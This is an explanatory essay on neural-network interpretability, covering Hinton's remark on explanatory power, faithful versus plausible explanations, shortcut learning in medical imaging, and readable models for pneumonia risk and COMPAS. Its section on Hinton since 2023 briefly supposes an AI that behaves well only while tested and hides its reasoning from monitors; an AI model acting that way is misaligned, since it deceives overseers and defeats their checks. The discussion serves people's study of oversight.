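# Whether deep learning can explain its own decisions, and why researchers disagree

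## What Hinton said and what it would mean for a network to explain a decision

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of written rules. The programs are neural networks, which turn an input (a photograph, say, or a sentence) into an output (a diagnosis, the next word) through layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the numbers that control the arithmetic, and it can produce a program that works well but that the people who trained it cannot explain. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists several reasons for wanting an explanation: checking a system before relying on it, finding its weaknesses, learning from it (as professional Go players have learned from Go programs), and explaining a decision to the person it affects, such as someone whose loan application a bank rejected on a system's advice.

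In spring 2017, The New Yorker published an article on automated diagnosis by the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had worked on neural networks for decades, as saying that a deep-learning system "doesn't have any explanatory power", meaning that it gives an answer but not the reason for it.

The setting was medical imaging, where a research team had announced that January a network that matched 21 board-certified dermatologists at recognising skin cancer, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI could soon take over medical diagnosis but don't ask how*. The team took a Google network already trained to sort 1.28 million everyday pictures and trained it further on 129,450 images of skin lesions, according to *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*. *A systematic review and meta-analysis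 of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports that the network sorted lesions into malignant, benign and non-neoplastic (not a growth at all) correctly 72.1% of the time, compared with 65.78% for the clinicians. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* notes that outsiders could not check the result because the team did not release its images. The network developed its criteria for melanoma during training, without a dermatologist supplying them.

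Others shared Hinton's assessment. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a letter to The Lancet responding to a December 2017 editorial, made the same complaint in almost the same words. Its writers had built a neural network for diagnosing sleep disorders two decades earlier.

### How a network reaches a decision

A network small enough to print in full shows where the difficulty lies. *Worked Example*, Piamsa-nga's handout for a machine-learning course, uses one with two inputs, two hidden units (units between input and output) and one output. Its task is "exclusive or", which means it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Nine numbers determine what the network does. Six are weights, each of which multiplies a signal passing from one unit to the next. The other three are biases, constants that the units add to their totals. People commonly call all nine numbers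 weights.

Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1. The first hidden unit computes 0.15 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 = 0.30, then applies the sigmoid, a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, which gives 0.574. The second hidden unit computes −0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 = 0, which the sigmoid converts to 0.500. These two results are the network's activations for this input. The output unit combines them, 0.30 × 0.574 − 0.25 × 0.500 + 0.05 = 0.097, and the sigmoid gives 0.524. This is above the cut-off of one half, so the network's answer is 1, which is correct.

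Every number is on the page, but we can explain why the network answered 1 only by repeating the calculation: the output was 0.524 because of 0.097, and 0.097 because of 0.574 and 0.500. In this case there is no better reason to find, because Piamsa-nga's nine numbers are starting values, before any training. They give outputs between 0.521 and 0.529 for the four possible inputs, so the network answers 1 to every input and was right by luck. Someone who checked this single calculation line by line would find no error and would not notice that it was luck.

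A network of the same shape can also do the task properly. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) describe a scheme in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* in which the hidden units count the active inputs. For two inputs, each hidden unit adds the inputs. The first switches on when the total exceeds 0.5, and the second when it exceeds 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and switches on if the result exceeds 0.5.

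| Inputs | Unit with threshold 0.5 | Unit with threshold 1.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here a person can state the reason as "at least one input is on, but not both". The weights don't contain that phrase. A reader works it out by watching what each unit does for every combination of inputs, then naming the units "at least one" and "both". This takes a minute with four combinations, but there are more possible photographs than anyone could try, and a network that classifies them has millions of weights. *Deep Learning* (2018), a critical appraisal of the field, notes that a programmer knows a quantity in ordinary software by a name such as "last_character_typed", but can identify a quantity in a network only as the activity of a certain node in a certain layer. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*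 (2022) grants that networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but still counts them as opaque because nobody can tell which algorithm the numbers carry out.

### How training sets the weights

Training begins with small random weights. If the weights all started equal, Rumelhart and colleagues point out, the hidden units would receive identical corrections and could never learn to do different jobs. In Piamsa-nga's first step, the inputs are 0 and 1, the target is 1 and the output is 0.524. The error, half the square of the difference, is 0.113. A backward pass, from the output towards the inputs, then calculates the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Each weight moves by half that rate in the direction that lowers the error. The weight from the first hidden unit to the output rises from 0.30 to 0.334 and the output bias from 0.05 to 0.109, while the weights on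 the first input don't change because that input was 0. The same inputs now give 0.548, slightly closer to 1. In the next step, both inputs are 1 and the target is 0. The network gives 0.552, and the correction lowers the output bias to 0.041.

This is backpropagation, and the network learns almost nothing from two steps of it. Rumelhart and colleagues report one run on the same task, with a single hidden unit and direct links from the inputs to the output, that took 558 passes through the four examples. They had drawn a solution by hand in which the hidden unit turns on when both inputs are on. When they examined the trained network, they found that its hidden unit instead turns on when neither input is on. Scientific American reports that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared a modern network to a box with millions of knobs, which training adjusts until the box gives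 the right answers for the examples.

Training adjusts each weight only to reduce error, and no step records what the weight is for. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows two terms from the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard for what experts cannot explain as a result. Training opacity means that they cannot say how the data led to these weights. Inference opacity, which Hinton's remark is about, means that they cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input.

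### Three questions in one remark

Saying that a network has no explanatory power could mean that it does not state its reasons, that nobody else can find them, or that it does not have reasons in the sense that people do. These claims are independent, and the evidence for each is different.

Whether a network states its reasons depends on what it can output. The skin-cancer classifier returned only scores for categories of disease, so it could not give reasons or answer questions about them. By contrast, *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of AI in neurosurgery, describes a surgeon who advises against operating on an aneurysm and can cite the patient's age and other illnesses, the aneurysm's shape and location, the estimated risk of rupture, and the record of comparable cases, all of which the family can question.

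People may still find out what a system relies on when it can't explain itself. Scientific American describes how the roboticist Dean Pomerleau trained an early network to steer a van, but it had trouble when a bridge appeared. He tested its responses to many images and discovered that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road. Researchers disagree about how much such investigations can reveal. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* reports that Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who helped build a network that predicts breast-cancer risk, believes people can understand these systems and calls the black-box problem "a myth".

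Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, are more pessimistic. They understand the fewer than 100 lines of code that define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and they can inspect its every weight and activation once it is trained. But they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. The interpretability gap is the difference between what a network can do and what anyone can correctly say about how it does it.

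Lillicrap and Kording argue that the gap might last because understanding requires a compact description, and some skills may not have one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, and any short list would leave out rules that matter. Recognising objects seems more like Go, because the visible world is full of particular facts (balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns hold them) that don't follow from any principle. Attempts to shrink networks trained on a standard set of photographs had stalled at around 100,000 numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand. The argument is a conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet understand such a network. Even if they are right, partial explanations are still possible, since Pomerleau found out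 about the grass without a compact theory of his network.

Whether a network has reasons in the human sense is a more philosophical question. A person's reason is something she thinks supports a conclusion and could defend if challenged, which a cause need not be. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a low standard, treating a network's computations over what it has learned as already an explanation of its output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard for representation. They require an internal component to have the function of carrying information about something outside the system, and to drive behaviour accordingly. They leave open whether current models have the mental states that lying would require. Grass caused Pomerleau's van to steer as it did, but whether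 grass was the network's reason depends at least as much on the meaning of "reason" as on the network. Pomerleau could correct the fault without settling that question.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can satisfy everyone who reads it and still fail because it is false about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output, while a plausible one convinces people.

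The counting network above shows how much the two can differ. When both inputs are active, it outputs 0 because both hidden units come on and cancel each other out. The explanation "The inputs match, so the answer is 0" sounds right and predicts all four outputs correctly, but no unit compares the inputs. A faithful explanation is also different from a good argument for the answer, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that helps keep them separate. For example, a textbook argument that a lesion is malignant may be medically sound but unrelated to what the classifier computed.

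Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge could see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Asking readers whether an explanation seems good would not expose the problem, because readers who need an explanation don't already know how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation shorter than the full calculation leaves something out. They instead ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

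Researchers try to explain decisions in different ways. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the decision by a separate method that leaves the model unchanged; a typical one scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A readable model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the steps that a network computes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. The paper classes it as post-hoc too, since it starts from a finished model, although it studies the model's internal computations.

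One of its main tools is intervention, which means changing something inside a network and checking whether the output changes. If we force the "both" unit in the counting network to stay off and run the four inputs again, the output for two active inputs flips from 0 to 1 and the other three stay the same. This shows that the output depends on the unit, whereas observation alone would have shown only that the unit comes on when both inputs do.

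### From image classifiers to language models

Hinton's remark concerned systems that produce no words, but language models will give reasons for an answer whenever a user asks. The question has therefore become whether those reasons are faithful to how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), which reports an early measurement, found that language models' more plausible explanations also tended to be more faithful, but it cautions that the sample was small.

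Researchers have responded to the interpretability gap in five ways. Hinton's response, recorded in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, is to trust results that hold up in testing, since radiologists cannot fully explain their judgements either. Cynthia Rudin, whose case Jacovi and Goldberg summarise, wants models that people can understand from the start instead of black boxes with explanations added. Defenders of post-hoc methods keep the black box and argue that a separate account of its decisions can still help the people who act on them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability expect to close the gap by identifying the steps a network computes and testing each claim by intervening on the network. Others think a language model, which can describe so much else in words, might learn to describe accurately how it reached its own answers.

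## The view that tested results matter more than explanations

Hinton explained his remark in *Deep Learning—A Technology With the Potential to Transform Health Care*, a short Viewpoint for doctors published in September 2018 in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. He granted that doctors, patients and regulators would prefer a simple explanation of how a network classified a case, including which hidden factors it used. But a network trained on a large data set typically relies on a huge number of weak regularities instead of a few strong clues. Hinton thought the features that capture these regularities were generally infeasible to interpret, because the meaning of each one depends on its interactions with uninterpreted features in other layers.

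He added that retraining the same network on the same data, from different random starting weights, produces different features in the middle layers. He took this to mean that a network can model the same data equally well in many ways, and that training is not a search for the "correct" hidden factors. If he is right, asking which factors lie behind a network's diagnosis may reveal something about one training run but nothing about the disease.

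Both points hold even for the tiny networks that compute "exclusive or". The "both" unit in the counting network is useful only because the output unit subtracts it, and the network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained learned a different hidden unit from the one they had drawn by hand. A reader can work out either network in minutes, so neither point rules out explanation by itself. Hinton's argument depends on the size of the networks that doctors would use.

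The philosopher Alex John London describes a similar fragility in a passage that Chan (2023) quotes in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*. A small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can alter the weight a model gives its features, and different initial settings can lead to different models. Even the order of the training examples can matter, according to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. Experiments are needed to determine how much retrained networks differ.

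AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes a broader case from the same premise, that networks consist of countless weak connections. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. But meteorologists do explain storms in terms of pressure and temperature, so the comparison counts against explaining a network part by part but leaves open whether a coarser description would work.

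### Judging a system by its performance

Hinton also argues that we already trust people who can't explain their decisions. In an interview for the University of Toronto, he wrote a "2" and asked what made it a two. People will name characteristics if pressed, he said, but he can draw twos that have none of them. Radiologists reading a scan are in the same position. He thought a computer would be more consistent than radiologists. When several radiologists measure an irregular tumour over some months, each may measure it differently, which makes it hard to tell whether it has grown.

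In December 2018, at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal, Hinton told WIRED that he was no expert in social policy but thought it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on an explanation of how an AI system works. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, reproduces the exchange. Hinton argued that employers rely partly on gut feeling when they hire someone, and that asking them to explain the decision forces them to make up a story. He said that a network that recognises pedestrians has learned perhaps a billion numbers, and that if simple rules could do the job, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. He thought regulators should instead run experiments to find out whether a system is biased, or whether it kills fewer people than a human driver would.

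The argument about pedestrians is a good reason not to expect a short list of rules to replace the network, but people may still be able to find out what the network relied on in a particular case. Pomerleau had no rules for steering a van, but he found out that his network relied on roadside grass.

Heather Roff, then at the University of Cambridge, objected to separating technical work from policy. She argued that even seemingly basic design decisions have social consequences, and that researchers whose work will need legislation should think about that while they design it. Her objection is compatible with regulating by performance, but it affects how that could be done, because someone has to decide which errors to count and for which groups of people.

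In February 2020, Hinton argued for this view on Twitter by asking readers to imagine they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. One was a black-box AI that could not explain how it worked but had a 90% cure rate, and the other was a human with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. A patient who would choose the human could still answer no, because the question is about a ban.

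*Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* summarises a similar calculation that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made for self-driving cars in 2017. RAND compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the conditions it modelled, the early start saved more lives within 15 years, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over 30 years, it saved more lives in every condition, and in many of them it saved more than half a million more.

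RAND's model and Hinton's question both start from a known success rate. In a real hospital, that rate is an estimate from tests on other patients, often done earlier and in other places. Most of the dispute over Hinton's view is about how far anyone can trust such an estimate without knowing how the system works.

### The 2017 debate

Four researchers argued about this at NIPS, the main conference on neural networks, before Hinton had written his Viewpoint. The occasion was a symposium in Long Beach, California, on 7 December 2017, whose proceedings Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues (2017) published as *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, who had helped to organise the symposium, defended the proposition that interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Kilian Weinberger and Yann LeCun opposed it. (The conference's own listing, NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann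 LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), leaves Weinberger out.)

LeCun's main point was that testing is what matters in the end. Doctors gave aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Drug companies test new medicines in stages, beginning with animals, and researchers stop a trial if too many patients die. Caruana replied that people can find some faults in the testing itself only if they can interpret the model. He gave the example of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that it did so because these patients had received faster and more aggressive treatment. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

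LeCun made a similar argument in another dispute at the same conference, after Ali Rahimi compared current machine learning to alchemy while accepting an award for an earlier paper. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun answered that understanding is good, but that historically engineers have almost always built the device before anyone had the theory. This is a reason not to delay research, but whether a hospital should use the device on patients before there is a theory is a separate question.

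In the abstract of a 2018 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana wrote that the most accurate models are usually not very intelligible and the most intelligible ones are usually less accurate. He and LeCun could therefore agree that an intelligible model might score lower on a test. They could still disagree about which model to use, because Caruana did not think a good test score was enough to make a model safe.

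Testing can miss rare failures. The NIPS announcement of *Interpretable Machine Learning* said black-box models would not suffice for self-driving cars, because engineers need to understand the cars' rare but serious mistakes. If a fault affects one case in a thousand, a random test of a thousand cases has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no example of it. If one example does turn up, it lowers the measured accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. Testers can use more cases or look for difficult ones, but to look for them they need some idea of what might go wrong. The asthma case is worse because a larger test of the same kind would have confirmed the error, since the records on which the model would be tested also show asthmatic patients surviving.

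### The philosophers' versions

London developed the comparison with drugs in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his observation that modern doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being certain why it works. *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) reports his broader view that opaque decisions based on association, without a theory behind them, are common in medicine. If doctors may rely on such decisions when careful studies have confirmed the results, it would be inconsistent to demand more of a computer. Demanding explanations could also do harm, because making some deep-learning systems more explainable may make them less accurate. Scott Robbins,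 another philosopher whom Rueda and colleagues discuss, grants that explanations are sometimes useful but denies that every decision needs one.

London's comparison is sound but limited, because diagnosis differs from treatment in some important ways. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, but a classifier's input changes whenever a hospital buys a new scanner or admits a different mix of patients, so evidence that it worked in one place may not carry over to another. A doctor who prescribes lithium can also usually say why she chose it for this patient (the diagnosis, the failure of other drugs), even though she cannot say how it acts on the brain. If a black box recommends the treatment, she may not know that reason either.

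Chan bases his objection to London on what doctors owe their patients. He argues that patients who can ask how a doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis are less likely to deny it, that patients cannot give informed consent without the rationale for a recommendation, and that they are more likely to persevere with an unpleasant treatment if they know why they are having it. He would still allow a doctor to use a black box as a writer uses a spellchecker, for suggestions she can confirm herself. He would also allow it for patients in desperate situations, when the likely benefit greatly outweighs the loss. This exception might well cover Hinton's cancer patient.

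*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* makes the related argument that medicine is a relationship between people as well as a way of curing disease. On this view, a reason is something the other person should accept or at least recognise as relevant, and a patient cannot assess the workings of a black box in that way. This objection would stand even if the system were perfectly accurate. Tests cannot settle how much it weighs against ten more cures in every hundred, because that is a moral question.

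The case for explanation is stronger when one patient's gain is another's loss. In discussing how to allocate livers for transplant, Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy matters a great deal if the aim is to get the most benefit from scarce organs. But patients who do not get a liver also have a claim to a fair procedure. Rueda and colleagues argue that this requires accountability, transparency and some protection against bias, and that an unexplainable algorithm threatens all three. Hinton's question does not address this conflict, because his patient chooses a surgeon and takes nothing from anyone else.

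Some people who favor testing still want interpretable models in certain cases. Boris Babic and colleagues argued in Science in 2021 that explanations produced after the fact are "fool's gold" because they need not be the actual reasons for a black box's predictions, according to *The AI/ML Wars* (2022). They wanted clinical trials for high-risk systems instead. But when there are more kidney patients than dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the outset, even if it were somewhat less accurate, according to HealthExec.

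In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical method has made an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as a decision that is justified or does not discriminate, and that there may be other ways to get it. For instance, an auditor can check whether a lending system discriminates by comparing its decisions for different groups, without interpreting its weights. In Krishnan's view, people who talk of a black-box problem mistake interpretability, which is one possible solution, for the problem itself.

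This view is more careful than the claim that only accuracy matters, because it allows that interpretation may sometimes be the best method. Its weakness is that an auditor can only make the comparisons she thinks of. Nobody would have checked whether Pomerleau's network depended on grass without some reason to suspect it.

### Whether people can explain their own decisions

Hinton and London both rely on the claim that people are opaque too. The classic evidence is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson of experiments on whether people can report the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their own experiments, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position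 as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually all denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their choices by drawing on common beliefs about what usually leads to such choices, not by observing the actual cause. In support, they cited experiments in which outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation guessed the same causes that the participants reported. If the participants had special access to the process, their reports should have been better than the outsiders' guesses. They did not conclude that such reports are always wrong, since a report will be correct when the common belief behind it is correct.

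In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 volunteers fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those who said only afterwards that they had noticed something. The others explained a choice they had not made. One man gave earrings as a reason, although the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers found no difference between these explanations and those for real choices in how specific, emotional or certain they were.

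These experiments partly confirm what Hinton said about made-up stories. A sincere and fluent explanation is poor evidence of what caused a decision. But the choices, between strangers' faces or identical stockings, were trivial, and nobody had thought about them beforehand or would be held accountable for them later. Even in the stocking study, a shopper who praised the knit may have truthfully reported that the last pair looked better to her but been wrong about why.

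Some professional decisions resemble these more than others. Seeing a shadow on a scan may be much like recognising a "2". But a surgeon deciding whether to operate on an aneurysm can list considerations that a colleague can check. If she gives a bad reason, others can challenge it whether or not it actually led to her decision. The psychological evidence undermines human explanations as accounts of what caused a decision, but it has much less bearing on their use as arguments.

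In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues concluded that people often hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We let a judge explain a decision by what she believed and was trying to achieve, without asking what happened in her brain, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be of a similar kind. This only partly supports Hinton's position, because courts require judges to give reasons, and someone who insists on equal treatment could require them of a machine as well.

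Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022). They argue that an algorithm should sometimes meet a higher standard of transparency than a person, and they apply the argument to automated transport. After a crash, it may be enough to know that a human driver thought the road was clear, but the engineers of a self-driving car need to know which part of the system to change. The comparison with people also tends to hide a difference of scale. A radiologist with a blind spot affects only her own patients, while a hospital chain can install the same faulty model everywhere on the same day. Engineers can also examine and alter the inside of a network, which no one can do with a radiologist's mind. Asking for more transparency where more is possible isn't unfair, provided that the inspection yields accurate information.

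### When the test shares the flaws of the training data

The main objection to relying on tests is that researchers usually test a network on cases held back from the same collection they trained it on. If something in that collection gives away the answer, the network can learn to use it and still pass the test.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed how this happens in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Early in the pandemic, several teams had reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The teams had often taken their positive images from new collections of COVID-19 cases and their negative images from older collections made elsewhere, so any difference between the sources also distinguished sick patients from healthy ones.

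DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way and measured them by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1. The networks reached about 0.99 on images held back from the same sources, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers then used several explanation methods and found that the networks relied not only on the lungs but also on features such as the edges of the picture and the letters that radiographers place on an image to mark left and right.

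Someone who shares Hinton's view can rightly point out that a better test, on patients from elsewhere, revealed the failure that the first, easier test had missed. This is a good reason to require outside testing, whatever else regulators require. But DeGrave and colleagues argued that outside testing is not enough, because a shortcut may work in other hospitals too. For example, if most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a network that has learned to recognise the position will do well in all of them, but it will fail on patients with early disease who are standing up. Those are the patients for whom a diagnosis would be most useful. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that researchers should examine what a network relies on before anyone uses it in a clinic.

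Trusting tested results requires a standard for the tests, and supporters of this view do not agree on one. LeCun's comparison with drugs suggests clinical trials, which Babic and colleagues also want for risky systems. A trial would measure what happens to patients and could catch a shortcut that affects them. But David Naylor, the physician who worked with Hinton on a companion article in JAMA, told the University of Toronto that most of these systems are diagnostic tests or predictive indices, which cannot reasonably be tested in the same way as other treatments. He wanted developers to validate them, introduce them carefully and assess their effects. He thought the belief that everything needs a randomised trial was one of the things that could slow adoption.

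American courts have faced this question with software that analyses mixtures of DNA, such as TrueAllele. Its manufacturer kept the source code secret, and courts mostly refused defendants' requests to see it. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* summarises the analysis of Edward Imwinkelried, a legal scholar who thinks the courts were right to admit the results, because validation studies can show that a program is accurate without anyone reading its code. But he treats a defendant's right to dispute the weight of the evidence as a separate issue. A study of average accuracy does little to help a defendant argue that the program was wrong in her case.

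One of Hinton's own predictions shows the risk of inferring too much from test results. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to The Decoder, he has since told the New York Times that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the speed of change, though he still thinks the direction was right. AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them. The networks did perform well on images, but reading images is only part of a radiologist's job.

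### What Hinton has said since 2023

Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn about the dangers of AI. On the television programme *60 Minutes* that October, he still held that people do not understand exactly how these networks do things. He said that people had designed the learning algorithm that produces the networks, and he compared this to designing the principle of evolution.

Hinton has also become more willing to describe the networks in human terms. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that large models such as ChatGPT-4 are much more like people than like computer programs. Fortune (2024) reports that he thinks they can understand what they are saying, and that he became alarmed when a chatbot correctly explained why a joke he had made up was funny. His earlier remark about explanatory power can still stand, because a system can explain a joke without being able to say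 how it arrived at the explanation. On his account, people are in much the same position.

His attitude to the lack of understanding has changed more. In 2018 he treated it as something patients could accept if the results were good. In 2025 he told the podcast One Decision that models currently do much of their reasoning in English, so people can follow it, and that it would be more frightening if they developed their own language and nobody knew what they were thinking. The same month he endorsed *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues that urges developers to preserve their ability to monitor the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.

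This may be a change in one part of his position but not in others. He could endorse the paper and still consistently oppose a legal duty to explain each decision. Monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of trouble can also be a way of checking its behaviour, which he has always favoured. The endorsement is harder to reconcile with his claim that people who are asked for reasons make them up, unless text written before an answer is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

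Hinton also has different systems in mind now. A skin-cancer classifier has one task, and doctors can count how often it is right. The AI that now worries him might have its own aims and behave well only while people are testing it. The cancer patient in his example could rely on a 90% cure rate because nothing in the example gave the surgeon a reason to perform differently after the tests.

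## The view that serious decisions need models people can read

The pneumonia model that Caruana cited in his debate with LeCun came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in their 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and records 46 features of each, including age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma.

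Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project. On this dataset, they beat logistic regression by about 0.02 in area under the curve. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers were also training a less accurate system that learned if-then rules. Caruana recalled in an abstract for AAAS that it learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

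The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real and caused by the aggressive treatment that asthmatics received. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes this treatment as hospital policy, while Caruana and colleagues write only that asthmatics usually went to intensive care. Either way, the records show how asthmatics do with aggressive treatment, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how they would do without it.

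The evidence that the network had learned the same pattern is indirect. Caruana and colleagues wrote that it "certainly" had, since the rule learner had found the pattern, but in slides for a talk Caruana (2017) wrote "probably". The researchers knew several ways to fix the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they decided against using it because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could find the negative weight and change it.

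Someone who prefers the network could reply that the project needed a readable model only to check it. That check would have caught the asthma problem, but it would not catch a pattern that only the more accurate network could learn, which is what worried Caruana.

### How an additive model works

Logistic regression is easy to correct but crude, because each extra year of age has to add the same amount to the score. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve learned from the data, so the risk can stay flat until 50, climb, and level off at 90. With three inputs, the model is:

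score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma)

The starting score b reflects how common death is among all patients, and each f is a curve that assigns points to each value of one input. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). One extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The example below is for an 86-year-old with asthma and a temperature of 41.6 °C. The starting score and the points for age and temperature are close to those in the 2015 model, but the points for asthma are invented.

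| | Points as learned | Points after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Temperature 41.6 °C | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Total | −1.15 | −0.55 |
| Risk of death | 24% | 37% |

A reader can see that the fever matters most and that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A doctor who knows why asthmatics survived can delete the asthma curve, which gives a risk of 30%, or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk, as in the last column. Nothing else in the calculation changes. But the +0.30 is a medical judgement, because the doctor can't learn from the model or the records how many points asthma should add. Most of the asthmatics received prompt treatment, and it would be unethical to withhold treatment to find out.

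The real model had 46 curves, plus ten terms for pairs of inputs (such as age and cancer), viewable as heat maps. Its area under the curve was 0.858, compared with 0.854 without the pairs, 0.846 for a random forest (which combines many decision trees), and 0.843 for logistic regression. If the neural networks kept their earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression, they would score roughly 0.86, about the same as the additive model.

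The curves also showed patterns that researchers had missed in the original project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. Yet Caruana (2022) notes that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which needs to predict what happens to patients under the usual care. Readers can judge whether such a pattern is a fault only if they know how hospitals treat patients and what the model is for.

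### Rudin's case for replacing black boxes

Caruana wanted models that doctors could inspect and edit. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants such models to replace black boxes wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that explaining a black box afterwards is no substitute for a readable model. She reasoned that any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that was right everywhere could replace the black box.

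Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99^130), and a defendant cannot easily show that an error changed the score. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider the charge separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS omits it.

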